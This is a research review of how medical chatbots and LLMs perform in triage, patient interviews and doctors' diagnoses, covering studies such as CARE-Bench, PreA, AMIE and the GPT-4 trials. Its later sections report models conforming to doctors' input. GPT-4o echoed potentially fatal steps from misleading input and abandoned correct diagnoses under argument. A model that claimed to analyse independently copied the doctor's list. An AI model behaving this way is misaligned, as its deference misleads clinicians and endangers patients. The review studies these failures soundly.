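In a follow-up on smaller models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the format can raise or lower accuracy. They used three models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. Answering in prose raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in Google's Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10 in the larger Gemma 3 12B. The team also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity during each vignette, and it distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whichever format the prompt specified. This suggests that the models had encoded the urgency and that the format affected how they turned it into an answer.

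### Tests that let the model ask

Neither format in the reply let the patient answer a question. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) built *CARE-Bench*, a test in which asking a question can be the right response. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and consultations so that the patient reveals the facts in up to three steps. The 11 models they tested asked for more information only 19.0% of the time when they needed it. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%.

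With the same instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases instead of 15.7%, a difference of three answers out of 51. But it also recommended professional care that the patient did not need, or did not need yet, more often: 56.9% of the time, up from 43.1%. Missing an emergency is usually the more harmful mistake, but a chatbot that sends most people to a doctor does little to help them decide whether to go.

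Longer conversations can expose a different failure, which a test that ends after one reply would miss. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots from South Africa, Kenya and India on simulated users over several turns. Some of the chatbots correctly identified an emergency and later backed down. Simulated patients predicted real users poorly in the Oxford trial, so this result is better evidence that the failure occurs than of how often it does.

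The product can also behave differently from the model behind it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent the same patient questions to GPT-5.3 by three routes. The replies included requests for more information in 54% of runs through the API, 76% in ordinary ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health. With GPT-5.4, these requests were more common through the API than in ordinary ChatGPT. The levels of care mentioned in the replies differed little between routes, so the Sydney team's use of the API may have affected the urgency of the replies less than how often they included requests for more information.

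OpenAI has also replaced the model that Mount Sinai tested, which was GPT-5 mini according to the study's log. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to US adults in July. At that time, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could choose GPT-5.6 Sol. Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions.

### Real conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied real conversations instead of invented patients. They used a crowdworking site to pay 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories. A program on each person's device removed names and other personal details before the upload. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, and 15,555 of them were about health. The conversations took place in ordinary ChatGPT,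 not ChatGPT Health.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the reply's safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high risk. Most conversations scored well, but the high-risk share ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In one high-risk conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the disease.

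The researchers then repeated the ratings for 5,657 conversations, this time giving Gemini a profile of the user's health and circumstances drawn from earlier conversations. Advice to fast, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but may be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. With the profiles, the share of conversations rated high risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. In India, it rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high risk, and the largest increase was in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, which triage tests leave out.

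A language model produced these risk ratings, and it may rate risk higher in general when given a list of someone's illnesses. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high risk without a profile, and found a specific fault in each. This makes false alarms somewhat less likely, but it was not a blind check by a clinician.

Without profiles, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose with each newer model, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the sample for that model was small. The scoring rule may explain part of the rise, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad reply. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking longer.

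The donated conversations predate GPT-5.5. In June, OpenAI reported that the share of health replies with a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Its monitors looked for factual errors, but many of the faults in the donated conversations were different, such as failing to refer someone to a doctor.

Even a complete chat history does not record what the person did next. The parent who asked about tuberculosis may have had the infant screened anyway, and other users may have ignored good advice.

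## Chatbots that interview patients and report to a doctor

A chatbot can also interview the patient and send the answers to a doctor before an appointment. The patient then doesn't have to know which symptoms matter or judge the chatbot's reply alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this arrangement in China. Consultations became shorter, but the doctors' notes did not detectably change. Google has tried a similar system with 98 patients in a Boston clinic, without a comparison group.

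### What the arrangement can fix and what it can break

Suppose Maria has an appointment with her doctor about her swollen calf. While she waits, a chatbot asks where it hurts, whether one leg looks bigger than the other and whether she has been on a long journey. She mentions her flight because of that last question. The chatbot then writes a report for her doctor that lists a blood clot as a possible cause. The doctor reads it, examines her leg and orders a scan, so Maria doesn't have to work out what "same-day assessment" means.

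This could prevent both failures in the Oxford trial, where users left out symptoms and then missed the right condition in the reply. But it also creates new risks. The report might leave out the flight or name the wrong leg. If it puts muscle strain first, the doctor may anchor on that, which means their own opinion shifts towards the first one they see. A doctor who has read Maria's story may also listen less carefully when she tells it, and miss something she never typed.

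Maria still has to decide to see a doctor. Patients in both studies had already decided to, and in Boston the clinic's staff had screened out emergencies. The Boston patients used the chatbot up to five days before their visit, which is too long to wait with a possible clot. A patient like Maria would depend on the staff or the chatbot to tell her to come in sooner.

### The Chinese trial

Many patients in China go directly to a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist knows almost nothing about them at the start. Tao and colleagues built a chatbot called PreA, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to take the medical history that a family doctor would normally supply. Between February and April 2025, they recruited patients and carers in the waiting rooms of two hospitals in western China. The analysis covers 111 specialists and 2,069 patients and carers, of whom 691 used PreA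 on their own, 689 used it with help from a medical assistant, and 689 did not use it.

Conversations with PreA took about three and a half minutes. Its report listed the patient's symptoms and history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggestions for tests and treatment. The specialist read it on the patient's phone just before the consultation, so no one could paste it into the medical record. In the control group, the report to the specialist contained only the patient's age and sex.

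| | Type of result | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | Measured | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |
| Ease of communication | Patient's rating out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Doctor's attentiveness | Patient's rating out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Report's help in coordinating care | Doctor's rating out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA (interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for each control report, but they still saved roughly a minute per patient. Help from an assistant made no significant difference, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot on their own.

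In a separate comparison, doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar doctors outside it saw 24.8. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to take part, so the participants may already have been faster than the others.

Basu's (2026) commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that consultations were shorter partly because patients did some of the work beforehand. Patients spent more time on the chatbot than they saved in the consultation. This was probably only a small burden, since patients of the participating doctors waited more than half an hour on average anyway. A more serious concern is that the consultations were already very short. The trial did not check whether the diagnoses were correct, whether patients had to come back or whether any came to harm, so it cannot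 show that three minutes were enough.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the times because patients knew whether they had used PreA, and doctors could tell from the report. Tao and colleagues describe the doctors' rating as a 113% improvement, but as Basu notes, almost any structured report would look useful next to one that gave only the patient's age and sex. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 60 thought it reduced their workload.

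### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system that Google built to hold medical conversations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE and primary care doctors interviewed actors playing patients in 149 scenarios. AMIE made better diagnoses, but everyone had to use text chat, which the doctors were not used to. Later versions were also tested in simulations. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026), AMIE managed an illness over several visits. In *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, Palepu (2026) announced a version that consulted by live video.

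*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's first use with real patients in a clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston completed a chat with AMIE. It asked about their symptoms, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Ninety-eight attended the appointment, and their doctors were due to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.

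A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen, with their camera and microphone off. The doctor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the chat significantly distressed the patient, if the doctor saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the doctor spoke with the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes.

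The supervisors didn't stop any of the chats, but added remarks in three. They asked one patient about symptoms to rule out an emergency and told another when to seek emergency care. In the third chat, they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version published in October, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

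None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would be many patients in a large health system. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people seeking help for their mental health and anyone without a computer. A doctor spoke to every patient before the visit, a safeguard that few clinics could afford, so the study cannot show how many patients would otherwise have acted on a mistake by AMIE.

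The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made appointments better, shorter or safer than usual. Google's announcement is titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Doctors did say in interviews that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport formed faster, but nobody compared this with visits without AMIE. Patients' attitudes to AI also improved after the chat, but they answered that survey after talking to the supervisor, which may explain part of the improvement.

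The diagnostic results have a similar gap. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors used each patient's records to decide on the final diagnosis. AMIE included that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases and put it first in 55. Other doctors, who did not know the source of each answer, rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, but rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

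But the clinic's doctors could examine the patient, read the medical records and consult AMIE's transcript. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with doctors who often had its help, and it included no group of doctors working without AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. If a doctor had accepted AMIE's suggestion and written it in the records, that entry could later have counted as evidence that AMIE was right. AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so such entries cannot explain the whole result.

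### Getting the facts from patients

Both studies suggest that a chatbot can take a fairly complete history. The doctors who reviewed AMIE's chats judged the past medical history inadequate in only two of the 98 cases, the family history in four and the list of medicines in one. Two further patients had to leave the study because the chat revealed a different concern from the one recorded in their chart. The reviewers could tell whether AMIE had covered the usual topics, but they could not know what a patient had kept back.

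Some patients need help before they can answer well. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a chatbot developed with 36 patients, carers and community health workers. The researchers played patients with poor reading skills, while the community members played researchers and decided what a good conversation should look like. People said they struggled to start a conversation, steer it and correct the chatbot's mistakes. One worried that giving the wrong information would ruin the consultation.

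The team changed the product in response to these sessions and two pilot studies. In the first pilot, 12 of 20 people preferred speaking to typing, so the team added speech recognition. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, connections were so poor that only 4 of 10 consultations were completed. The team made the chatbot tolerate delays and work partly offline, which raised completion to 98% in a simulation of a very bad network. The team also made video tutorials of up to 30 seconds each for people unsure how to begin.

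The team then ran a randomized trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. All of them used P&P Care, and about half watched the tutorials first. Judges who did not know which group each person was in read the conversations and scored the person's awareness of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the tutorials and 2.34 without. People who watched the tutorials also had longer and more complete conversations, so even a chatbot that asks questions can get more information from patients who know what to expect. The benefit was smaller in rural areas, where doctors are often scarcest.

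The two groups gave their own awareness almost the same ratings. People without the tutorials seem not to have noticed what they were missing, which is a good reason not to leave patients to decide alone what to mention.

The trial did not compare P&P Care with ordinary care, because there were too few doctors and many did not want to be recorded. It also did not test whether designing the chatbot with users made it better, since both groups used the same chatbot.

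An experiment with PreA, a chatbot that a closely related team designed in a similar way, also shows little about how much users' help improved the design, because users had helped design both versions tested. Tao and colleagues retrained PreA on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics and tried the original and retrained versions on simulated patients. The retrained version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%, much like the hurried doctors in the recordings. These results are a reason to be cautious about training chatbots on ordinary consultations.

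### Mistakes in the report and anchored doctors

Neither PreA's trial nor AMIE's was designed to count mistakes in the reports that doctors received. AMIE's supervisors watched for danger during the chat, before the system had written its summary. An error like the wrong date for the operation could end up in that summary. Li and colleagues report that none of P&P Care's replies contained made-up information. A perfect score over more than 2,000 conversations may be partly due to checks that missed something.

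Doctors may also make decisions without reading the chatbot's report. In surveys covering 60 visits, Boston doctors said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary in 16. Staff had to email these because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. In the other 44 visits, doctors found the material helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. The survey did not establish whether those changes were for the better.

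Tao and colleagues tested whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's conclusions. They trained a program on 876 clinical notes to distinguish those for patients who had used PreA, about two thirds of the total, from those for patients who had not. It did little better than chance. The two groups of notes also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the model's content.

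The evidence has two weaknesses. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from PreA writes an ordinary note about the wrong disease, with nothing in it that would lead the program to flag it. Each specialist could also see patients from every group, so habits picked up from PreA's reports might have carried over to the control patients. Basu argues that future trials should record directly when doctors accept, change or reject the model's suggestions.

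The same result also gives no sign that PreA improved decisions. If its reports had often led doctors to a diagnosis or test they would otherwise have missed, the notes would probably have differed. PreA's clearest benefit in the trial was therefore the time it saved.

PreA's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases. For history, diagnosis and tests, PreA's report clearly disagreed with the doctor's note in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. Where there was neither agreement nor clear disagreement, the doctor had left that part of the note blank. The doctors had read PreA's report before they wrote anything, so they may have agreed because PreA was right or because they followed it. Asking some doctors to write down their own diagnosis before opening the report would help separate these explanations.

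PreA's designers tried to limit anchoring by listing evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. In 15 seconds, a doctor probably has time to read the diagnoses but not much of the evidence. Showing the model's confidence might not help either, because AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right. Several of the doctors who supervised AMIE thought it performed well but warned about anchoring and over-reliance.

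### Whether doctors still listen

Doctors in Boston said that AMIE let them spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. That could leave more time to listen, or it could discourage doctors from asking questions that the chatbot didn't ask. In the Chinese trial, patients who had used PreA alone rated their doctors as more attentive, although the consultations were over a minute shorter. This is evidence that a report doesn't make doctors seem distant, but patients may have given generous ratings because they knew they had received something new. The improvement in attentiveness ratings was not significant among people with high incomes or in children's departments.

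A patient can also feel heard by a doctor who has missed something important. Neither study tested for this, which would require comparing what patients said during the visit with what the doctor wrote down.

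## Doctors using GPT-4: a null result and a redesigned workflow

In a trial from late 2023, doctors with OpenAI's GPT-4 scored hardly better on written cases than doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups. The small gain is surprising because doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses, so they should get more from a chatbot than the public does. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the trial still matters because researchers later reused its cases and scoring to test whether a different way of working would help.

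### Fifty doctors and six cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US doctors, about half of them still in specialist training. They randomly assigned 25 to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT alongside their usual resources, such as Google or UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. The other 25 could use their usual resources but no language model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes and was told to put quality before speed.

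The vignettes came from a 1994 study of older diagnostic programs and described real patients, with their history, physical examination and laboratory results. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 had probably not seen them in training. The researchers avoided simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced terms that would give the answer away, such as "livedo reticularis", which they changed to a purple, red, lacy rash.

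Doctors' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show that GPT-4 helped, but it could not rule out a gain of several points. Doctors with GPT-4 also had somewhat higher odds of a correct final diagnosis and finished each case about 80 seconds sooner, though both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

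### What the score rewards

These percentages are shares of the 19 points available for each vignette, not shares of correct diagnoses. The scoring is based on structured reflection, a method from medical education in which doctors write down the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. For each vignette, participants named three possible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each one, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests.

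| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Maria's swollen calf can show how the points add up, though it was not one of the six cases. Suppose a doctor lists a blood clot, a muscle strain and a skin infection (3 points). She gives all the supporting findings (6), such as the long flight for the clot, but only some of the opposing ones (3). She concludes that it is a clot (2) and orders an ultrasound (2). Her score is 16 out of 19, or 84%.

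A second doctor lists the same three conditions and gives every finding for and against them (15 points). He then settles on muscle strain, which is plausible but wrong (1 point), and suggests next steps that are only partly right (1 point). He scores 17 out of 19, or 89%, although his patient may go home with a clot.

Nearly four fifths of the points are for the list and the reasons. This limits how much credit a doctor can get for a lucky guess at the diagnosis. But it also rewards thorough writing, which is easy for a language model and hard for a doctor with ten minutes per case. That may explain part of GPT-4's lead.

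The median scores of the two groups of doctors differed by only half a point. An earlier version of the paper, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gives the medians to one decimal place, which correspond to 14.5 points with GPT-4 and 14 without it. GPT-4 alone had a median of 17.5 points.

### What "GPT-4 alone" means

Even without the doctors, GPT-4 had human help. The researchers refined a prompt over several attempts, and one of them pasted it in with each vignette and its questions. They ran this three times, so the 92% is based on only 18 answers, which helps explain the wide interval around GPT-4's lead. According to the earlier version, the prompt included the same worked example that the doctors received, but the published paper describes it as "0-shot", meaning without examples. The doctors had no training in writing prompts.

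Perhaps the doctors gave GPT-4 worse input. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) checked this in the chat logs of this trial and of a later one on treatment decisions. It sorted the cases by how much of the vignette the doctor had entered: all of it, selected parts, a summary, or short queries like those typed into a search engine. In separate interviews, one doctor explained that summarizing kept ChatGPT from "going down rabbit holes", and another did not want to hand over all the thinking.

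No approach was associated with higher scores, although the researchers had expected the doctors who pasted in the whole vignette to do best. Incomplete messages from the public were one plausible cause of failure in the Oxford trial, but missing facts cannot explain why these doctors scored no better than the rest, because they gave GPT-4 the same facts as the research team did.

This evidence is limited because the doctors chose their own approach, and those who pasted everything may have been the ones who found a case hardest. Siden and colleagues also could not reliably classify the instructions that went with the text from the logs, so the prompt remains a possible explanation. The way doctors used the replies is another. Goh and colleagues suggested either training doctors to write prompts or building good prompts into the software.

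### A gain on treatment decisions

The later trial had a more encouraging result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on management, which means choosing tests and treatments, often with no single right answer. Doctors received the information for each of the five cases in stages and could not change earlier answers.

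In one case, a 72-year-old whose gallbladder has just been removed develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The doctor has to decide on the first tests, blood thinners and monitoring after the patient goes home. An answer can earn up to 23 points for reasonable decisions, under a scoring guide that a panel of experts helped write. One sample answer earned 21 points and another 8.

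Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. A score of 40% is not a failing mark, because the scoring guides include points for everything the experts found reasonable.

The guides did not deduct points for wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, though this explained little of their gain. One reviewer, who did not know which group had written each answer, rated similar shares as potentially causing severe harm, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

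The figures do not support a sharp contrast between GPT-4's effect on doctors' treatment decisions and its effect on their diagnoses. The management trial's gain of 6.5 points lies within the first trial's interval of −4 to 8, and the management trial had almost twice as many doctors. In that trial, the gain was largest on the questions about diagnosis, at 12.1 points (interval 3.1 to 21.0).

The trials differ more clearly in the gap between doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. The doctors scored 16 points lower on diagnosis and less than one point lower on management. But GPT-4 was also less impressive on the management cases, so the doctors had a weaker performance to match. Its 7.3-point lead there over doctors without it could be due to chance.

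### Two opinions and a comparison

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap on diagnosis by changing how doctors and the model work together. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they tested 70 doctors on the same six vignettes with the same 19-point score. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions rather than retraining it.

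Under these instructions, the doctor and the model each assess the case. The model then produces a table that shows where its diagnoses and the doctor's agree and disagree, with a short critique of each. The doctor can discuss any of this with the model before submitting a final answer.

The 43 doctors in the "AI second" group first answered with their usual resources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read its analysis and comparison, and kept or revised their answers. The 27 doctors in the "AI first" group pasted the vignette at the start, so they saw the model's five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. The comparison table was optional for them.

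Doctors scored 85% on average with AI first and 82% with AI second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On final diagnosis and next steps, which make up four of the 19 points, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (interval 1.1% to 16%).

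In the AI-second group, the score on those four points rose in 52 of 146 cases after the doctor saw the model's analysis, and fell in 12. The number of cases with full marks on this part rose from 61 to 88. Most of the overall benefit came from fewer very low scores. The system failed to include the comparison in 10% of AI-second cases, and in one case it mislabeled a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as a fever, which the doctor corrected.

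The paper gives the model's own score as 87%, 89.5% and 90% in different places. All three figures describe the same 30 answers, five for each vignette. The mean is 87% and the median is 89.5%, or 17 of 19 points. A few poor answers pulled the mean below the median. The 90% in the abstract appears to be the rounded median.

The choice between the model's median and mean affects how large the remaining gap looks. The abstract compares the model's median of 90% with the doctors' means, which puts the doctors 5 to 8 points behind. When means are used for both, the doctors were 2 to 5 points behind, and the trial found no significant difference. The median is the right figure to compare with the first trial's 92%, which was also a median. The scoring may also have understated the model's performance, since graders counted only its first three next steps and nobody had told it to put the best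 ones first.

Doctors using the new system scored close to, but no higher than, the model alone on both measures, so the trial found no complementarity.

### Whether the workflow made the difference

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the first trial to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration. The table shows all three trials, with median scores in the first column and mean scores in the other two.

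| | Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | Management, ordinary GPT-4 | Diagnosis, customized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 74% | 35.7% | 75% |
| Doctors with the model | 76% | 43.0% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| Adjusted gain in points (95% interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | 9.9 (4.7 to 15), 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model alone | 92% | 43.7% | 87% |

The new trial randomized only the order of the opinions. It had no group using ordinary ChatGPT and no separate group without AI. The 75% figure for conventional resources comes from the answers that the AI-second group wrote before consulting the model.

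The AI-second group's gain was therefore measured by comparing the same doctors before and after they used the AI. Some might have improved just by reconsidering the case. They also knew they would get a second attempt, so they may have put less effort into the first. A group that took a second look without AI would have shown how much these effects contributed to the gain.

The AI-first group's gain is more convincing. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to start with or without the model, so comparing the AI-first answers with the other group's first answers is close to an ordinary trial of AI against no AI. It is slightly weaker because they assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors rather than individuals. The two groups also differed somewhat, with 56% of the AI-first doctors coming from one Boston hospital, compared with 35% of the others. Still, this is fair evidence that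 the system helped doctors with these cases, though it does not show which part of the system helped.

Crediting the workflow requires comparing the new trial with the old one, in which doctors used ordinary ChatGPT. The comparison is reasonable because both trials used the same cases and scoring, and doctors without the model scored almost the same in both. The model alone also did no better in the new trial, so a more capable model is unlikely to explain the doctors' improvement.

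But the doctors in the second trial had more experience with AI. In the first trial, 16% used language models at least weekly, while in the second, 39% used generative AI that often. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of the earlier participants were first-time users, but the earlier trial's table shows that 16% had never used a language model. Using the table's figure, the share of newcomers fell from 16% to about 9%, a smaller drop than their paper suggests.

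In the new trial, a facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole vignette and reminded them to question the model's conclusions. In the first trial, doctors could use GPT-4 however they liked, and Siden and colleagues found that on four of the six cases, one or two doctors had not used it at all. The two trials had different graders, too.

The difference between the trials could also be due to chance. The gain in the second trial was larger than in the first by about 8 points for the AI-first version (range roughly 0 to 16) and about 5 points for the AI-second version (roughly −2 to 11). These ranges are rough calculations from the published intervals.

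The results also fit a simpler explanation than collaboration, that doctors reused the model's answers. The AI-first doctors read a good answer before they wrote anything, and most of the points were for listing findings that the answer already contained. A doctor who copied the model's answers would have scored about 87%. The comparison table was optional for these doctors, yet they did at least as well as the group for whom it was a standard step, which would be surprising if the table were the main reason for the gain. A direct test would randomly assign doctors in the same trial to ordinary ChatGPT or the customized version.

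### Anchoring in both directions

The order of opinions matters because whoever gives the second opinion can anchor on the first. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors in the AI-first group anchored on the model, but they did not measure this directly. Anchoring on the model raises a doctor's score when the model is right, so good results do not rule out anchoring.

Asking the doctor to answer first is the obvious remedy, but the model can then anchor on the doctor's answers. In the AI-second group, the model received the vignette and the doctor's answers in the same message. Its standing instructions were to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but the researchers noticed while reading the transcripts that it often seemed not to do so.

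To check, they compared 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the vignettes. In the AI-second group, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. The AI-first doctors had not written anything before the model answered, so the researchers compared the model's lists for that group with answers from AI-second doctors, and found all three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. The doctor's next steps also reappeared more often when the model had been given them, in 52% of cases compared with 24%.

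The 48% and 3% correspond to 14 and 1 out of 29 cases. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The model had the same medical knowledge in both groups, so many of its suggestions must have come from the doctor.

This weakens the second opinion in two ways. The model lists five diagnoses, so if three are the doctor's own, only two are new. Their agreement is also misleading. Suppose Maria's doctor suggests a muscle strain and the model's table then lists it as a point of agreement. The doctor will probably feel more certain, although the model may only have repeated the suggestion. Nearly all participants in the trial said the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

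### When the doctor is wrong

Repeating a doctor's ideas does little harm if the ideas are good. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the ideas are bad. The study first repeated the earlier comparison on a larger scale, giving GPT-4o answers that doctors had written in the 2024–25 trial. When the model was given a doctor's diagnoses, its list included at least three of them in 79.4% of runs, compared with 8.3% when it was not.

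The main experiment tested eight models on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models were run at several levels of reasoning, which made 21 versions in total. Each version analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and the case with misleading ones. The misleading input omitted the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take, many of them harmful.

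With the expert's input, all 21 model versions listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Much of this gain may have come from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. With misleading input, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was significant in 14 versions. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

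The harmful steps are more worrying than the lost diagnoses. Of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in its 20 attempts. GPT-5 repeated 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%, both at their highest reasoning levels. The models had been told to analyse the case independently, so a doctor could easily mistake a repeated step for the model's own recommendation.

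The researchers also argued with the models. They made a case for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen correctly.

| | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to nearly every argument, so its agreement was little evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5 with reasoning seldom abandoned a correct diagnosis, but it also rejected most valid corrections. A model that changes its answer less readily is therefore safer when the doctor is mistaken, but less useful when the doctor has noticed an error in the model's answer.

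Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors ask a model that conforms easily to the user's view for its answer before giving it their own. They also found that when the doctor's input began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three models they tested largely recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and still benefited from good input. In GPT-5, however, adding such a statement did not reliably reduce the most dangerous suggestions.

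These simulations used prepared text, so they show how doctors' input changes a model's reply but not what doctors then do with that reply. Because the models differed widely, the anchoring in the GPT-4 trial may be much weaker in current systems. Each system would still need testing, because more reasoning did not reduce anchoring equally in every model family.

### Using the model during or after the diagnosis

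One way to keep the model independent is to show it only the case. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* with PULSE, a medical model that searches published research before giving a diagnosis. PULSE's top diagnosis was correct in 57.3% of 82 difficult cases in endocrinology, the study of hormone disorders. Junior specialists working without it averaged 34.6%, and one senior specialist reached 65.9%.

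Five junior specialists diagnosed each case themselves, then read PULSE's output and could change their answer (serial use). Three other junior specialists and three doctors in training had PULSE's output alongside the case from the start (concurrent use).

Serial and concurrent users were similarly accurate. The serial users' first choice was correct in 47.6% to 56.1% of cases, and the concurrent users' in 45.1% to 62.2%. But the two groups differed in how closely they followed PULSE. In the serial group, the doctor and PULSE were both right or both wrong in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the doctor, compared with 63% to 88% in the concurrent group.

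Huang and colleagues suggest that late advice makes doctors converge on the model, while early advice gives them more ideas to think about. One might have expected the opposite, since anchoring should be strongest in doctors who see the model's answer first. The serial users corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes after reading PULSE's output, but they also abandoned some correct diagnoses.

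The comparison is weak evidence for either order. The groups were very small and made up of different doctors, and only the concurrent group included trainees. The concurrent users may also have agreed with PULSE less because some of them paid less attention to it. That would fit their results, since they did better than PULSE in more cases and also worse in more cases.

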